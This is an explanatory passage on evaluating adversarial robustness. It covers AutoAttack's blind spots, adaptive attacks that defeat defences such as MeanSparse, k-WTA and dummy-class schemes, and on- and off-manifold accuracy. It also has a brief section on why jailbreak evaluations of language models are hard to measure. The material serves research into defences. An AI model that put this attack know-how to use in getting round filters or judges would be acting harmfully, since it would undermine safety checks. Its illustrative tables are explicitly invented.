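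Most purification defences cannot enter the leaderboard. According to the project's description, its rules exclude defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop, because these often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. The rules would exclude DiffPure because it adds random noise, and Defense-GAN because its search is an optimisation loop.

### When the standard test is too weak

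RobustBench lists two scores for each network, one from AutoAttack and one from the strongest reported attack. The two scores usually match. The exceptions include four networks made by adding a component to an adversarially trained network. One such component, MeanSparse, removes small variations around the average from the network's internal signals.

| Addition | Original network | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, strongest known attack |
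|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each added component raised the network's AutoAttack score, but under a better attack the modified network scored slightly below the original. For MeanSparse, the better attack approximated the gradient through the new component. For the Neural ODE block, which processes signals with a differential equation, adding perturbations prepared on the original network was enough. Bunzel still ranks MeanSparse first, at 75.28%.

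In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues also found that several defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. They examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Nearly all the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves, but they had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

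The successful attacks were mostly simpler than the ones they replaced. The team stayed as close as possible to ordinary gradient descent, ran it on the whole defence including any preprocessing, and spent most of its effort on the loss. A loss is consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. If the loss is inconsistent, even the input that maximizes it may still be classified correctly.

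One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the k largest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input change which signals are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient becomes useless. AutoAttack reduces one such network's accuracy to 18.50%. Thirty restarts of the gradient-free Square Attack, together with APGD-CE, reduce it to 7.40%.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, describe a newer defence that exploits AutoAttack's goal, which is to stop the correct class from having the highest score. The defence gives every real class a "dummy" partner, so a network for ten classes has twenty outputs. Training pushes the network to label attacked cats "dummy cat", which the finished system reports as "cat". If an attack lowers the score for "cat" to 2 while "dummy cat" has 5 and "dog" has 4, AutoAttack has met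 its goal, but the system still answers "cat". Yu and colleagues changed the attack's loss so that it lowers both cat scores, and the accuracy of a leading defence of this kind fell from 58.61% to 29.52%.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Croce and colleagues partly accept this, since they invite outside researchers to submit adaptive evaluations. AutoAttack is therefore best used as a minimum test that every defence should pass.

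Even this minimum varies in practice. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test images, 40 steps instead of 100 and no FAB attack, and acknowledges that the evaluation misses some borderline images as a result. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) used 1,024 images, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points when accuracy is near 50%.

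*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects on threat-model grounds that simple detectors recognise nearly all AutoAttack images at 8/255, so such attacks would rarely succeed in practice. But AutoAttack is not designed to evade detectors, and a real attacker who knew about one would try to. Tramèr and colleagues describe how to do this by perturbing the input until its internal representation in the network matches that of a natural image from another class. Detection rates are therefore poor evidence when the attack ignores the detector, just as purification scores are when the attack ignores the purifier.

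### Signs of a faulty attack

An evaluator cannot prove that no better attack exists, but some results reveal that an attack is broken. Carlini and colleagues recommend these checks, among others:

- Many small steps should work better than one large step.
- Doubling the number of steps should make no difference. If it does, the attack had not finished.
- Attacks that use gradients should work better than attacks that do not. If they don't, the gradients are probably misleading.
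- A larger ε should make the attack succeed more often, until it succeeds on every image.

The last check needs changing for on-manifold attacks. If people recheck the labels, an on-manifold attack need not succeed on every image, however large ε is, because a perfect classifier is right everywhere on the manifold. The success rate still should not fall as ε grows, because a larger limit allows every change that a smaller one does.

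*Auto-ART* runs some checks of this kind before the main evaluation, such as comparing attacks that have access to the network's internals with attacks that do not. But Carlini and colleagues warn that their list of checks is not sufficient, since a completely ineffective defence could pass all of them.

### Tasks without a norm ball

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluation has become harder as researchers have moved from image classifiers to language models. An attacker who replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog has not fooled a classifier, so researchers need to limit how much the picture may change. A language model may be required never to explain how to build explosives, whatever the prompt, so the attacker faces no comparable limit.

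Success is also harder to define. Researchers often ask a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. If a defence filters answers with a similar model, the filter and the judge can miss the same harmful answers, and the defence gets a nearly perfect score. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes experiments hard to repeat. According to Rando and colleagues, human experts in 2025 still found better attacks than automated searches did, so no equivalent of AutoAttack could replace them.

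They advise that a paper make clear whether it studies a real security problem or tries to advance scientific understanding. Showing that someone can cause serious harm is useful even when "harm" has no exact definition. Scientific work benefits more from narrow problems that researchers can measure properly, such as robustness in a norm ball. The four numbers in the next part are for scientific work and cannot replace a test against a realistic attacker.

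### Four numbers in place of one

A single robust accuracy doesn't reveal whether the failures lie along the manifold or away from it. An evaluator could instead report four numbers for the same network and the same ε. With P as the projection onto the tangent space at each image, they are the shares of test images that the network classifies correctly

- with no perturbation (clean accuracy);
- under every δ with Pδ = δ and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε (tangent-only accuracy);
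- under every δ with Pδ = 0 and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε (normal-only accuracy);
- under every δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε (unrestricted accuracy).

To estimate the restricted scores, the evaluator runs the usual gradient attack but projects each step onto the tangent or the normal space, as Shamir and colleagues did. An L2 limit suits this better than an L∞ limit, which is enforced by clipping each value separately and can push a perturbation out of the allowed space. For example, if the only tangent direction is (0.6, 0.8), clipping that step to 0.7 per value gives (0.6, 0.7), which points partly off the manifold. Shrinking the whole step keeps its direction. Clipping pixels to their valid range can cause the same problem, which shrinking the step also solves.

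Each restricted attack has fewer options than the unrestricted one, so the true scores must satisfy

unrestricted ≤ tangent-only ≤ clean and unrestricted ≤ normal-only ≤ clean.

Real attacks are imperfect and can break this order, so the evaluator should also count an image as an unrestricted failure if either restricted attack succeeds on it.

Tangent-only accuracy will often be the higher of the two restricted scores because there are so few tangent directions. A useful control is an attack confined to the same number of random directions. If it lowers accuracy as much as the tangent attack does, the network is not especially vulnerable in the tangent directions.

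This tangent-only test also covers only small changes. A latent attack can follow a curved manifold and rotate or thicken a whole letter, so someone who holds the artefact view would also want to see how the defence performs against latent attacks.

### What the decomposition of risk adds

The four numbers correspond closely to the terms in Zhang and colleagues' bound on adversarial risk. For a flat manifold, adversarial risk is 1 minus unrestricted accuracy, ordinary error is 1 minus clean accuracy, and the risk from perpendicular perturbations is in effect 1 minus normal-only accuracy. But the bound uses the on-manifold risk at 2ε, twice the limit in the tangent-only test, and none of the four numbers corresponds to the nearby-normal risk (NNR). An evaluator therefore has to measure unrestricted accuracy rather than calculate it from the other three.

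Zhang and colleagues' construction with narrow intervals shows that guessing unrestricted accuracy from tangent-only and normal-only accuracy could be badly wrong. With 116 intervals and ε = 0.01, clean and tangent-only accuracy are both 100% and normal-only accuracy is about 99.1%, but diagonal perturbations reduce unrestricted accuracy to 0%.

The same paper's experiments also show why labels need checking. In one, the data lie on a circle of radius 1, and a point is labelled positive if x₁ > 0. At ε = 0.3, an ordinary network had an adversarial risk of 19.8%. The rule that generated the labels would itself have a risk of about 19.4%, since that share of the circle lies within 0.3 of the line x₁ = 0. An attack can push these points across the line, where the other label is correct, but the definition of risk counts that label as an error. Almost all the network's measured risk was therefore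 unavoidable.

### A worked comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. One image classifier uses adversarial training, a second is trained on on-manifold attacks, and a third has a purifier in front of an ordinary network. The attacks on the third account for the purifier, and people have checked the labels.

| Defence (invented scores) | Clean | Tangent-only | Normal-only | Unrestricted |
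|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 88% | 74% | 80% | 66% |
| On-manifold training | 95% | 85% | 4% | 1% |
| Purification | 90% | 62% | 31% | 24% |

Someone who holds the artefact view would choose on-manifold training, which has the best clean and tangent-only accuracy, and would disregard its normal-only score of 4%. Adversarial training comes second on tangent-only accuracy and purification last. Someone who holds the full-robustness view would rank the defences by unrestricted accuracy, which puts adversarial training first with 66%, purification second with 24% and on-manifold training last with 1%.

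Under the threat-model view, an evaluator can rank defences only after describing the attacker. If all mistakes are equally bad, the evaluator can compare defences by overall accuracy, which is the average of clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, weighted by the share of inputs that come from attackers.

| Attackers (invented scenarios) | Adversarial training | On-manifold training | Purification |
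|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| 5% of inputs, full knowledge, any perturbation | 86.9% | 90.3% | 86.7% |
| 20% of inputs, full knowledge, any perturbation | 83.6% | 76.2% | 76.8% |
| 20% of inputs, unaware of the purifier, normal perturbations only | 86.4% | 76.8% | 89.2% |

If attackers are fully informed, on-manifold training is best until they send about 10% of the inputs, and adversarial training is best above that. Purification comes first only in the last row, which uses the purified system's normal-only accuracy of 86%, the figure the evaluator would measure if the attack ignored the purifier. That result would matter to a defender who could be sure that attackers will never learn about the purifier, but under Kerckhoffs' principle, a defender should not rely on that. None of the four numbers is the right test for an attacker who can submit any picture, such as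 a phone thief.

The 86% would be a serious mistake in a report about informed attackers, and the other scores give a reason to suspect it. Clean accuracy is 90%, so a score of 86% would mean that normal perturbations break only 4% of the images beyond the 10% already misclassified. Tangent perturbations break another 28%, so the two kinds can separately account for at most 32%, but the unrestricted attack breaks 66%. At least 34% of all images would then have to withstand each kind separately and fail only when an attack combines them. The interval construction proves that this can happen, but a faulty normal-only attack is a likelier explanation. The correct score of 31% means that normal perturbations break 59% of the images, which removes the discrepancy.

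For adversarial training, tangent perturbations break 14% of the images, normal ones break 8%, and the unrestricted attack breaks 22%. The four numbers don't determine what share of the images fails only under combined perturbations. That share is zero if no image fails under both tangent and normal perturbations, but 8% if every image that fails under normal perturbations also fails under tangent ones. An evaluator can settle this by publishing the results for each image.

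### Rules that all three views can accept

Adapting the attack to the defence is as important for on-manifold tests as for tests over the whole ball, because a purifier can hide on-manifold errors from a badly designed attack. Every attack restricted to the manifold should therefore run through the complete system. Evaluators should report what the attacker knew, how many attempts the attack had and how it handled any randomness.

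Evaluators also need to describe their estimate of the manifold, including its training data, its number of directions and how accurately it reproduces clean images. Estimates for photographs differ so much that "on-manifold accuracy" has no clear meaning without these details. A second estimate helps to check whether a ranking depends on the first. If two defences swap ranks when the evaluator switches from an autoencoder to principal directions, the evidence does not support ranking them by tangent-only accuracy.

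People should check the labels of attacked images both when the attack changed the network's answer and when it seems to have failed. If they now see a different class in an image, a network that changed its answer may be correct, and one that kept its old answer is wrong, as the invariance attacks on digits showed. When there are too many images to check, a random sample from each group is enough to estimate how many scores need correcting.

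Finally, an attack's failure to stay on the manifold is not evidence that the network is robust there. Suppose a latent attack on 1,000 correctly classified images finds errors for 400, and the evaluator discards 250 of these because the attacked images lie too far from the estimated manifold. Counting the 250 as successes for the defence would give an on-manifold accuracy of 85%. But the network may still make on-manifold errors near these images that the attack did not find. Until someone runs an attack that stays closer to the manifold, the results support only a range, from 60% if all 250 have an on-manifold error nearby to 85% if none do. Any discarded errors within the norm ball still count against unrestricted accuracy.
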